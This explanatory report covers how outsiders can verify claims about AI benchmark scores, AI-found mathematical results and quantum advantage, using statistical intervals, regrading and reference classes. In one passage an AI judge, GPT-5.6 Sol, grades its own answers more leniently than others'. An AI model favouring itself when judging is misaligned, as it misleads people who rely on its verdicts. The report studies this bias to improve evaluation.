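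3. Use problems that the model cannot have seen, if possible. With a public benchmark, run the original problems first and then new ones of the same kind. Close off any route to the answers as well. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix.
4. Decide how to count technical failures. Grok 4 scored 2% on 48 Tier 4 problems in July 2025, which is one problem solved, but connection errors had interrupted 8 others. If it would have solved all eight, its score would have been 19%. A tester who cannot repeat the failed runs should report both figures.
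5. Grade blind. Hide the model's name and the lab's claimed score from the grader, and mix in answers from other models.
6. Compare the answers problem by problem if the lab has published them. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes reruns of three models on 14 public benchmarks. On one benchmark, the official run and the rerun had used different examples despite following the same recipe. On another, the official record contained blank answers, each scored as zero. The total scores alone would not have revealed either problem.
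7. Report the number of problems, the number of runs and an interval for the score.

An AI judge may favour its own answers even when the names are removed. In the tests behind *K-Bench* (2026), two of the three AI judges also graded their own answers without names attached. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest judge on the panel but much less strict with its own answers, and this bias was about twice the gap between the first and second models on the leaderboard. Grok 4.5 showed almost no such bias. A model may recognise its own style, so it is safer to use a different model as the judge and have people check a sample of the verdicts.

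### How uncertain a score is

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI systems on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Experts supplied the problems, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Each system tried each problem once, with an eight-hour limit for most problems and no cost limit. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex harness with web access, got 49 right.

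A score of 98% on 50 problems is only an estimate of how often the system would succeed on similar problems. The usual formula for a 95% interval, with p̂ for the measured rate and n for the number of problems, is:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

Here it gives 94.1% to 101.9%, which is impossible at the top and too optimistic at the bottom. The formula works badly near 0% and 100%. Wilson's method avoids this by looking for every true rate p that could plausibly have produced the result:

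|0.98 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / 50 )

A true rate of 89.5%, for example, has a standard error of 4.3 points. The measured 98% is 8.5 points higher, which is just within 1.96 standard errors. The highest true rate that meets the same test is 99.6%. So 49 right out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 90% to 99.6%, or from one failure in ten to one in 250. That difference would matter a lot to a physicist who wants to use the answers unchecked.

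Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 right, which gives an interval of 81% to 97%. The two intervals overlap, but comparing the results problem by problem is more informative because both systems tried the same problems. Astra solved every problem that Opus solved, plus three more. If the two were equally good, each of those three would be equally likely to favour either system, and all three would favour the same one a quarter of the time. Astra's six-point lead is therefore weak evidence that it is better.

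The interval also assumes that the 50 problems are a random sample of some larger group. But the organisers invited experts they knew, and some fields produce suitable problems more easily than others.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) had seven models each try 100 programming tasks up to five times, and it separates two sources of uncertainty in their scores. The choice of tasks added 3.3 to 5.5 points either way, while variation between runs added 0.4 to 1.9.

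Which interval applies depends on what the outsider wants to know. For someone who reruns the lab's own tasks, only the variation between runs matters. If both sides averaged five runs on these 100 tasks, a four-point gap would suggest that their setups differed. But someone who wants to know how the model will do on other programming work needs the wider interval, and rerunning the same 100 tasks will hardly narrow it.

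### How far labs' scores differ from outside scores

Most scores never get an outside check. Reuel and colleagues looked at about 50,000 combinations of model and benchmark and found that 98.2% had a result from only one party. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that independent checks take weeks to months to arrive, so readers on launch day normally have only the lab's number.

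When several organisations report a score, they often disagree. Reuel and colleagues could compare 181 sets of results, and in 94 of them (52%) the scores differed by more than 5%. They do not say which side usually reported the higher score, and their 5% threshold does not account for chance variation.

Donahue (2026) found in *Close, But How Close?* that labs' scores were on average 5.0 percentage points above outside scores across 194 pairs, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 6.6. American and Chinese labs did not differ significantly. This is the broadest estimate of the gap, but it is rough. Donahue used language models to match the names of models and benchmarks across sources, and an audit of the project's methods found 27 problems. Some pairs may also compare tests with different methods, in which case exaggeration does not explain the whole gap. SPAR's *How We Built This*, which explains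 the project's methods, presents a gap of 0.2 points as typical. That is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0 unless a minority of large gaps accounts for most of that average.

The cases below fit that pattern, but they are examples, not a random sample. Artificial Analysis produced the outside score for MiMo-V2-Flash, and Epoch AI produced the others.

| Model | Benchmark | Lab's score | Outside score |
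|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | GPQA | 65% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1 | SWE-bench Verified | 76.3% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | GPQA | 69.8% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | GPQA | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | GPQA | 83.7% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | GPQA | 71.5% | 71.7% |

Epoch AI did 16 runs of its own and attributed the ten-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to different settings. For GPT-5.1, gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) attributes the gap to the harness and notes that GPT-5.2 scored 74%, which was closer to OpenAI's number.

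Epoch AI found no significant differences between its own GPQA scores and the labs' figures, but the lab's figure was higher for six of the seven models whose makers had published one. Across all seven, the labs' figures were 1.1 points higher on average. Epoch AI's standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so its comparison could easily have missed a small but consistent exaggeration. For an eighth model, Mistral Large, the company had endorsed a third party's score of 48.6%, and Epoch AI measured 51.3%. No other vendor's preferred figure was as far below Epoch AI's, though this difference is also within the margin of error.

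Outside scores can also be too low, because outside testers may not know how to get the best performance from a model. When Epoch AI made major improvements to its SWE-bench Verified harness and raised its token limits in February 2026, the models it retested scored significantly higher. Part of any earlier gap between its scores and the labs' therefore came from Epoch AI's testing setup, not from exaggeration by the labs.

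### When the grader is wrong

An outside evaluator may have made a much larger error on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 32.3% on 70 of them. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 82.6% for the same model on 56 of those 70, with the questions unchanged. The choice of problems cannot explain the gap, since the model would have scored 66% on all 70 even if it had failed the other 14.

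Ansari and colleagues, most of them at Yale, attribute most of the gap to differences in how the two groups evaluated the answers. Ansari's team did not have the official solutions, so its physicists derived their own. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require someone with access to both sets of solutions to compare them.

The physicists found clearer mistakes elsewhere. One PHYBench problem is to find the tension in a rope tied around three balls that support a fourth, each ball weighing P. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the official answer was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the automatic grader compared how the expressions were written and gave no credit. Across three benchmarks drawn from public exercises, the physicists reviewed 152 apparent failures and blamed the model for only four.

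TheoPhysEval had a similar problem with its human experts. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. They then consulted the experts who had supplied the problems and found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the corrections, those answers turned out to be right.

But checking only the questions a model failed can push its score too high. On the physics questions in a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only those that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in an earlier set of runs. They excluded flawed questions, which cut the test from 202 questions to 116, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing 86 questions on which a model scores zero would by itself raise 47.3% to about 82%. The removals may all be justified, but any faults that helped the model stayed in the test.

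A tester should therefore also recheck a random sample of the answers marked right. This matters less for TheoPhysEval, because its answers are mostly numbers that are hard to guess, and a wrong answer would match a wrong solution only if both contained the same mistake. That could still happen, since some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems.

Programming tests sometimes accept bad answers. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that four maintainers of projects used in SWE-bench Verified reviewed AI-written fixes and would have rejected many that had passed the automatic tests. The fixes came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, so the rejection rate may differ for the rest, but a passing score does not mean that a project would accept the code.

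A consistent grader can still be wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) covers four ways of grading the same 2,160 attempts at tasks. In one comparison, verdicts matched on only 56.2% of attempts, although an AI judge that graded the same attempt twice gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time.

### Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. Most outsiders could therefore not rerun any tests on the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on 11 June, instead collects the public evidence.

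Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding software flaws and working out ways to exploit them. Epoch AI examined the two skills separately because the evidence was different for each.

Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index for exploitation and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

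Epoch AI also worked out why some people had seen no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some had relied on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5 and weaker than the version Anthropic gave its partners. Others had compared the models on benchmarks where both scored close to the maximum. Newer, harder tests showed a clear gap.

Many of the index's scores come from the labs' own reports, and Epoch AI read others off published charts, so the index is not an independent replication. Epoch AI also had to guess the highest achievable score on some tests. For ExploitGym, it assumed that only 65% of the flaws could be exploited, though any figure of 50% or more would have given similar results. The evidence for a jump seems strong because the jump appears on several tests, including some run by the UK government, but the seven-month figure is much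 less certain.

No suitable public benchmark existed for finding flaws, so Epoch AI looked at how many serious vulnerabilities 21 major organisations had recorded. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and organisations that suddenly search much harder will find more flaws even with an older model.

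Other evidence suggested that older models were already good at finding software flaws. AISLE, a security company, said that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, although recognising a known flaw may be easier than discovering it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than those tools. But curl is only one project, and the earlier tools may have left little to find.

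Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that its practical advantage over earlier models on a fixed budget was unclear. The advantage may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. A direct test would give the old and new models the same code and the same budget, then count the confirmed flaws. In April, only Anthropic and the organisations it had chosen could have run that test.

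### Who can test what

| Evaluator | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| The lab | What its best internal setup achieved | That anyone else would get the same result |
| An outsider using the lab's public service | What customers can get with a stated harness and budget | What an unreleased version or a larger budget achieved |
| An outsider running downloaded weights | What that exact model can do, in a test that others can repeat years later | How the lab's own service performs |
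| A private evaluator with early access | What a model can do before its release | That the lab would have let it run and publish any test it liked |
| A government body with early access | The same, possibly including security-sensitive tests | Much that the public can check, if the terms or results are secret |
| A reviewer of public evidence | Whether separate sources point the same way | Anything that none of the sources measured |

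Researchers don't need a lab's consent to repeat a benchmark on a model with downloadable weights, but the lab's own comparisons with rival models may still be poor. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 reports on such models and found that the developers had rerun the rival models under the same conditions as their own in only 8.

Evaluators need a lab's cooperation to test a model before release. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* notes that METR and Apollo, another organisation that tests AI models, do some safety evaluations in partnership with labs. A lab that dislikes the results can refuse to cooperate next time, which gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient even if the lab doesn't ask for it. Payment raises the same concern, so evaluators should disclose both payments and partnerships. Epoch AI says that xAI paid for its evaluation of Grok 4 and supplied computing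 credits, but that Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and publishes every result. It published a score of 2% for Grok 4 on Tier 4, which is some evidence that the payment did not bias the evaluation in xAI's favour.

Governments can sometimes test models that the public cannot use. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tested Mythos Preview while access was restricted. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But AISI could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems, a limit that it published with its findings and that the journalist Tom Quinn reported.

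Much less is public about testing in the United States. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose details. If a lab says its model was tested under this framework, outsiders cannot tell which version the government tested, what it tested for or what result would have counted as a failure.

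## Results that outsiders can check directly

Outsiders can verify some claims without access to the vendor's system, because checking the answer takes far less work than finding it. If a machine gives 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, anyone can check this with one multiplication, without knowing who built the machine or how it found the factors.

Correct answers, however many, can't prove a vendor's claim that its system is faster than any rival, because they contain no information about the rivals' speed. A critic can refute the claim with one program that is at least as fast as the vendor's system.

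Outsiders can easily check the energy of a quantum annealer's answer. For an Advantage2 chip, they add up at most about 46,000 terms, one for each qubit and coupler, which a laptop does almost instantly. Showing that no lower energy exists is much harder, because an exact solver's proof for a large spin glass may consist of millions of discarded search branches.

### Three AI results from 2026

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. One such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches space around each point, is 1 everywhere. Subtracting the square of the second number from the first undoes the map. The conjecture was that any polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere can be undone by another polynomial map.

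According to the Jacobian conjecture, every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. To check such a counterexample, a reader first expands the determinant and confirms that all the variables cancel, leaving a nonzero constant. The reader then finds two different points that the map sends to the same place, which proves that the map has no inverse. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

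The unit distance conjecture takes more work to check. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. A disproof needs a rule that produces ever larger arrangements of points, and a proof that the number of pairs keeps growing faster than Erdős allowed. A single arrangement isn't enough, because the conjecture is about growth. According to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026), an internal OpenAI model produced a disproof that month, and nine outside mathematicians verified it. Most readers have to rely on those mathematicians rather than on OpenAI.

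The third result is about the "seed" numbers behind widely used US standards for elliptic-curve cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied them without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000, and some people suspected a backdoor. People trying to find their origin had followed an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. Anthropic (October 2026) announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal Claude model had traced them, in under half an hour, to an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from the clock.

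An outsider can check this by running the generator from the same starting point and comparing its output with the published seeds. Each seed is 160 bits long, so even someone who tried every second of the 1990s as a starting time would have a chance of only about 2 in 10⁴⁰ of matching a given seed by accident. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result and reported it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (October 2026). The match makes a deliberate backdoor much less plausible, but it doesn't prove that the curves have no weakness.

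### What a correct answer leaves open

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also promoted the results, acknowledged that the model had found only solutions already in the literature. He and Weil deleted their posts.

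The model was still useful because it found papers that the site's own maintainer had missed. Checking the proofs would not have exposed the error, because a proof can be correct without being new. Novelty is also hard to prove, because no search can rule out a forgotten paper that already contains the solution. This risk was much smaller for the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, because both were famous and specialists would probably have known of a solution.

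A correct answer also leaves open how the vendor got it:

- Human help. A counterexample looks the same whether the model found it alone or a mathematician suggested the main idea. Outsiders would need the full record of prompts and replies to tell.
- Failed attempts. Suppose a lab runs a model on 700 open problems, solves seven and publishes those seven proofs. All of them may be correct, but readers won't know that the success rate was 1%.
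- Cost. The failed attempts count here too. At $50 an attempt, each of the seven solutions cost $5,000, not $50.
- Generality. One solved problem proves that the system can produce such a result at least once. It says little about the next problem, which may need a different idea.

Outsiders could test the last three more fairly by choosing the problems in advance and having the vendor report every attempt. The vendor might solve only a few, but the success rate would be meaningful.

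### Checkable answers and disputed speed

IBM, the Flatiron Institute and the software companies Algorithmiq and BlueQubit helped launch the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public site, in November 2025. Quantum teams post problems and results there, and anyone can post a classical challenge. The tracker's *Benchmarking quantum advantage* defines advantage as doing a task more efficiently, cheaply or accurately than "is known to be possible" with classical computers alone, so a claim of advantage is relative to the classical methods known when it is made.

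One early entry, from BlueQubit, had an answer that was easy to check. It used "peaked" circuits, which produce one particular string of bits much more often than any other. Whoever builds the circuit knows the string in advance, so checking the machine's answer takes no simulation. According to IBM's *Quantum Advantage Tracker*, a Quantinuum machine found the string in about two hours in October 2025. BlueQubit estimated that its classical method would need 3.2 million years. By February, new classical methods were solving BlueQubit's problems in times ranging from a few seconds to an hour, so the quantum machine no longer had a speed advantage, though its answer was still correct.

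### IBM's certificate of accuracy

On 30 July 2026, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced that they had solved a "classically intractable problem" in about 15 minutes. The task was to sample the outputs of a random quantum circuit. Nobody knows the right outputs of a circuit that is too hard to simulate, so the team needed another way to show that the machine had worked. Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, describe the method:

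1. Build a circuit entirely from Clifford gates, which ordinary computers can simulate efficiently.
2. Add check qubits that signal errors, and keep only the runs in which none of them does.
3. Measure the fidelity of those runs, meaning how closely the machine's quantum state matches the ideal one. A perfect match is 1.
4. Insert T gates, which make the circuit hard to simulate, but only in places where they don't disturb the checks.
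5. Estimate how much fidelity the T gates could cost by turning harmless errors into harmful ones, and subtract it.

In the revised version of the experiment, the team measured a fidelity of 0.38 and estimated the loss at no more than about 0.01. After allowing for statistical error, the team was 95% confident that the fidelity of the hard circuit was at least 0.349.

This is a certificate of accuracy, and it needs weaker assumptions about errors than earlier methods. However, an outsider cannot confirm it from the list of outputs alone, because it depends on measurements from IBM's machine, a general model of its noise and the assumption that the T gates add no errors of their own. It also does not show how hard the circuit is to simulate. To judge that, Martiel and colleagues relied on estimates for known classical methods, and they said that better methods might appear.

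Better classical simulations appeared within weeks. The first circuit's 70 qubits were arranged in a line, which let Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, calculate along the line instead of forwards in time. They computed the exact probabilities of all 2,051 outputs that IBM had published. From these they estimated a fidelity of about 0.35 (interval 0.30 to 0.40), consistent with IBM's lower bound of 0.284. Their results therefore supported IBM's claim about accuracy but undermined the claim that the problem was intractable.

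Manabe and colleagues had checked IBM's samples without producing their own, but they estimated that producing samples of similar quality would take 10.6 minutes on the same 256 processors. IBM's team then joined the ends of the line to form a ring. In November, Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) reported in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* that they had sampled the new circuit too.

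| Circuit | IBM's result | Classical result |
|---|---|---|
| 70 qubits in a line, 468 T gates | 2,051 samples in 16.1 minutes, fidelity at least 0.284 | Exact probabilities of those samples in 37.3 minutes on 256 graphics processors |
| 64 qubits in a ring, 314 T gates | 1,389 samples in 14.5 minutes, fidelity at least 0.349 | 1,389 samples in 14.4 minutes on eight graphics processors, fidelity at least 0.908 |
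| 64 qubits, revised, with more early T gates | Fidelity at least 0.162 | Beyond the methods of Qiu and colleagues |

Qiu and colleagues also sampled an earlier 70-qubit circuit that had no T gates. The new method took 21 minutes, whereas IBM's team had estimated classical times of up to 10²⁵ seconds for that circuit, or about 300 quadrillion years.

The checks had made the 64-qubit ring easier to simulate. A T gate can go only where the checks would miss a certain type of error, and good checks leave few such places early in the circuit. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of the 73 layers, and 278 were in the last ten, where T gates add little to the computation needed for a classical simulation.

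IBM's team responded within a week of the classical submission by posting a revised circuit with 35 T gates in its first half. The revised circuit also has fewer check qubits and a weaker fidelity bound. This is consistent with a trade-off between making a circuit easy to check and making it hard for classical computers, but Qiu and colleagues show that no general law requires one. The revised circuit has gone a few weeks without a successful challenge, which is only weak evidence that none will come.

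### IBM's other two results

IBM announced two more results on the same day and presented all three as demonstrations of quantum advantage. Ivezic (2026), in *IBM Declares a “Quantum Advantage Era.” The Three Papers Make Different Claims*, objects that the evidence for them differs in strength. Neither of the other two results has a bound like the sampling experiment's.

In *Observable Estimation in the Absence of Classical Verification*, Barron, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) ran a 56-qubit circuit forwards, disturbed it slightly and ran it back to measure how much of the original signal returned. With no disturbance the right answer is exactly 1, so they used that case to correct the others. If noise reduces the undisturbed signal to 0.4 and the disturbed one measures 0.3, the corrected estimate is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. This assumes that noise shrinks both signals by the same proportion.

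The team tested the assumption under five conditions, including a second IBM processor and deliberately added noise. The raw signals varied by a factor of two, but the corrected ones agreed to within 0.03. This is good evidence that the correction is stable, although an error common to all five conditions would not show up. On shorter circuits with known answers, the correction gave values that were slightly too high. Two leading classical methods agreed with the machine at opposite ends of the range tested and disagreed in the middle. Barron and colleagues therefore call the quantum estimate the most credible of those they considered, which is a weaker claim than calling it correct.

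Leviatan, Watad and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Structure in Prethermal Floquet Dynamics with Precision Quantum Computation*, studied slow oscillations in a simulated magnet of up to 74 qubits. They could compute exact answers for up to 35 qubits. For larger magnets, they compared different ways of correcting for noise and repeated selected time steps on Quantinuum's machines, which use trapped ions instead of IBM's superconducting circuits. The results agreed, so a fault peculiar to IBM's hardware is unlikely to explain the results at those steps. The latest time steps depend on an extrapolation that can introduce bias.

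Nobody appears to have published a classical reproduction of either result by early December 2026, though challenges may appear on the tracker before they become papers. IBM and Algorithmiq point out in a joint release (IBM, 2026) that the echo problem had already been public for eight months. How much this matters depends on how many capable people tried to solve it.

### Quantinuum's game

Sampling experiments compare a quantum machine with the best available classical methods. *Experimentally Testable Quantum Advantage in Shallow Circuits* (2026) notes that the performance of those methods is not a proved limit on classical computing. Quantinuum's researchers designed a game that has such a limit, which Benedetti, Marin-Sanchez and colleagues (2025) describe in *Unconditional and exponentially large violation of classicality*. *Nature Communications* had published the study by September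 2026, according to Swayne's *Game On* (2026).

A referee secretly divides all strings of n bits into two halves and sends the player a quantum superposition of every string in one half. The player gains a point for returning a string from the other half and loses a point otherwise. The referee divides the strings using a hidden string u. A string x goes in one half if the number of positions where both u and x have a 1 is even, and in the other half if it is odd.

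With three bits and u = 101, the "even" half is 000, 010, 101 and 111. A classical player can only measure the superposition, which reveals one of these at random, and then return something else. Four of the seven remaining strings are correct, so the average score is 4/7 − 3/7 = 1/7. In general, the best possible classical score is:

1 / (2ⁿ − 1)

At 37 bits that is about 7 in a trillion, practically the same as guessing. On a perfect machine, a quantum player would win every round by applying one operation that turns the superposition of one half into a superposition of the other. The referee can check each answer with a simple count.

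Benedetti and colleagues played the game on Quantinuum's H2 machines with strings of up to 37 bits, using 55 qubits. They scored above the classical limit at every size. At 37 bits, a classical strategy would have scored that high only about once in 400 repetitions of the whole experiment.

The limit is a theorem, so no future program can beat it. But the theorem assumes that the player receives one copy of the quantum state and no other information about u. At 37 bits, a classical player with a few dozen copies could measure them all and work out u. *Provable and Verifiable Quantum Advantage in Sample Complexity* (2025), an earlier theory paper on the game, reports that the advantage also disappears if the player receives ordinary samples instead of quantum states. The game therefore demonstrates an advantage in using a quantum state, but does not show that the machine solves ordinary problems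 faster.

The experiment also had loopholes, which Benedetti and colleagues disclose. The referee and the player were parts of the same machine, and if neither part is trustworthy, together they can produce a perfect score without any quantum computing. Closing this loophole would take two separate computers and a channel that can carry quantum states between them.

### How much trust each claim needs

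The table orders claims by how much trust in the vendor they require, from least to most. It leaves out the claim that no classical computer could ever do the same task, because without a proof, even the vendor doesn't know whether that is true.

| Claim | Example | What an outsider must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A short calculation confirms the answer | The Jacobian counterexample, the seeds, the energy of an annealer's answer | Nothing from the vendor |
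| A long proof is correct | The unit distance disproof | The reviewers, unless the outsider can follow the proof |
| A public model gets a certain benchmark score | A score that outsiders have rerun | That the vendor still serves the same model |
| A machine beat a proved limit | Quantinuum's game | That the vendor kept the hidden string from the player |
| A machine is accurate where nobody can compute the answer | IBM's newest circuit, the echo and the magnet | The vendor's measurements and its assumptions about errors |
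| An unreleased model gets a certain benchmark score | OpenAI's first FrontierMath score for o3 | The vendor's account of the model, the settings and the grading |
| The system worked alone, quickly or at the first attempt | The half-hour that Claude took to trace the seeds | The vendor's account of everything that happened before the answer |

One announcement can contain claims from several rows. Valsorda's reproduction confirms where the seeds came from, but confirming how long the search took and how much help the model had would require Anthropic's records.

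## Turning the evidence into a probability

Forecasters who give "the claim" a single probability are usually combining several questions. At least three deserve separate probabilities: whether the claim is true as worded, whether it will survive a year of attempts by outsiders to refute it, and whether it matters in practice.

The answers can differ a lot, as they did for Google's first sampling experiment. In October 2019, Google announced that its 53-qubit Sycamore processor had drawn a million samples from a random quantum circuit in 200 seconds, and that the Summit supercomputer would need 10,000 years to do the same. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (LaRose, 2024) traces what happened to the 10,000-year estimate.

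| Date | Classical time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 10,000 years | Google's estimate |
| February 2020 | 195 days | Another team's estimate |
| March 2021 | 5 days | A real run, but with correlated samples |
| November 2021 | 15 hours | A real run on 512 graphics processors |
| June 2024 | 86 seconds | A real run on 1,432 graphics processors, with three times as many samples |

Google was right about its own processor. *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (Hangleiter, 2026) reports that researchers later calculated the quality of the samples directly and got Google's value within the margin of error. Google's estimate of 10,000 years held only for the algorithms it knew, and a better estimate appeared within four months. The lead lasted more than four years, and even the run that ended it used about three times as much electricity as Sycamore. Hangleiter believes that quantum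 computers have achieved an advantage but calls this task nearly useless.

The claim that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems was false, but the literature search behind it was useful to mathematicians.

### A reference class of quantum claims

A reference class is a set of similar past claims whose outcomes give a starting probability. The counting rule should come before the counting, because it is easy to pick a rule that produces the expected answer. Here is a fairly strict one:

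- A claim counts if a team said publicly that a quantum machine had done a specified computation faster than any known classical method could. Each paper or announcement counts once.
- The claim must have been public for at least a year by 5 December 2026.
- A claim has fallen if someone has run a classical program that does the same task, at the same size and with at least the same quality, in no more time than the machine took. Estimates and theorems are not enough.

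The first condition excludes three results on D-Wave machines. Google reported a 100-million-fold lead in 2015, but the team said it was not claiming a general speedup. D-Wave's 2,600-fold lead of 2017 covered only general-purpose heuristics, and a later claim was only about better scaling. That leaves D-Wave's claims of 2013 and 2024.

LaRose lists other claims up to March 2024. Most of the later ones come from Hangleiter's review and from Hagar (2026), in *The NISQ Trap*. Five entries are boson sampling experiments, in which photons pass through a network of beam splitters and the task is to sample where they come out. USTC is the University of Science and Technology of China.

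| Date | Team and task | After one year | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | D-Wave, optimisation | Fallen | Fallen |
| October 2019 | Google, random circuits, 53 qubits | Standing | Fallen |
| December 2020 | USTC, boson sampling | Standing | Disputed |
| June 2021 | USTC, random circuits, 56 qubits | Standing | Standing, perhaps within reach |
| June 2021 | USTC, boson sampling | Standing | Disputed |
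| September 2021 | USTC, random circuits, 60 qubits | Standing | Standing |
| June 2022 | Xanadu, boson sampling | Standing | Disputed |
| April 2023 | Google, random circuits, 67 and 70 qubits | Standing | Standing |
| April 2023 | USTC, boson sampling | Standing | Disputed |
| June 2023 | IBM, a simulated magnet under repeated pulses ("kicked Ising"), 127 qubits | Fallen | Fallen |
| March 2024 | D-Wave, simulated magnets, up to 567 qubits | Standing | Partly fallen |
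| December 2024 | Google, random circuits on its Willow chip | Standing | Standing |
| Published 2025 | Quantinuum, random circuits, 56 qubits | Standing | Standing |
| Published 2025 | USTC, random circuits, 83 qubits | Standing | Standing |
| Published 2025 | A newer boson sampling experiment | Standing | Standing |
| October 2025 | Google, "Quantum Echoes", 65 qubits | Standing | Standing in July 2026 |
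| October 2025 | BlueQubit, peaked circuits on a Quantinuum machine | Fallen | Fallen |

Fourteen of the 17 claims (82%) still stood after a year. According to the latest reports, eight still stand, four no longer stand, and five are in between.

Survival rates differed greatly between types of task. All 12 experiments with random circuits or boson sampling survived their first year, but only two of the other five did. A forecaster judging a new claim about optimisation or simulated magnets should therefore start nearer 40% than the overall average of 82%.

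The probability should also depend on how long specialists have worked on the classical side of the problem. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) warns that on classically unstudied problems the target can change drastically from one day to the next. BlueQubit's circuits were new, and their lead over classical methods lasted about four months. A critic's failure to match a result classically is not always reassuring either. In August 2026, Manabe and colleagues judged that IBM's 64-qubit ring was out of practical reach of the exact methods they had considered. By November, Qiu and colleagues had sampled it with an approximate method.

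### Weaknesses of the count

With only seventeen cases, Wilson's method gives a wide 95% interval for the one-year survival rate, from 59% to 94%. Even that is too narrow, because the outcomes are not independent. LaRose cites the same classical algorithm against all four of the older boson sampling experiments. These four are also the cases on which the reviewers disagree. LaRose calls them "weakly refuted", meaning that the algorithm could probably simulate them on a machine available soon, while Hangleiter counts them as simulated.

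A looser rule gives a very different rate. Hagar, a historian and philosopher of science, finds that all but one of the flagship demonstrations since 2018 were defeated within 18 months. His count includes demonstrations whose structure turned out to be classically tractable and those covered by a theorem about what classical computers can simulate. For example, nobody has reproduced the Willow samples, but Hagar considers that claim closed because of a general theorem about noisy random circuits. Such a theorem is relevant to whether noisy machines have a long-term future, but it doesn't produce the samples, so it is a poor guide to whether a rival will match a particular machine by next December.

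Quantum Echoes, the one exception in Hagar's count, isn't entirely secure either. Google's supplement describes an approximate classical method that would take minutes to hours per circuit on the Frontier supercomputer, compared with 2.1 hours on the quantum processor. Google ruled the method out because nobody can check its error at 65 qubits.

The sample is also skewed toward claims that drew attention. Hagar counts more than 40 announcements of this general kind since 2018 from American and Chinese groups, but the table has only 16 from those years. Some of the missing ones would fail the first condition. Others probably drew no challengers, which makes them look the same as claims that survived a challenge.

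Fame has the opposite effect on people's impressions. Hangleiter informally polled quantum computing researchers and found that fewer than half believed anyone had achieved quantum advantage. Many knew that someone had simulated Google's 2019 experiment, but didn't know that no one had simulated its larger successors. Live Science's *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'* similarly says that most such achievements "ended up being topped", which is true only under a loose rule.

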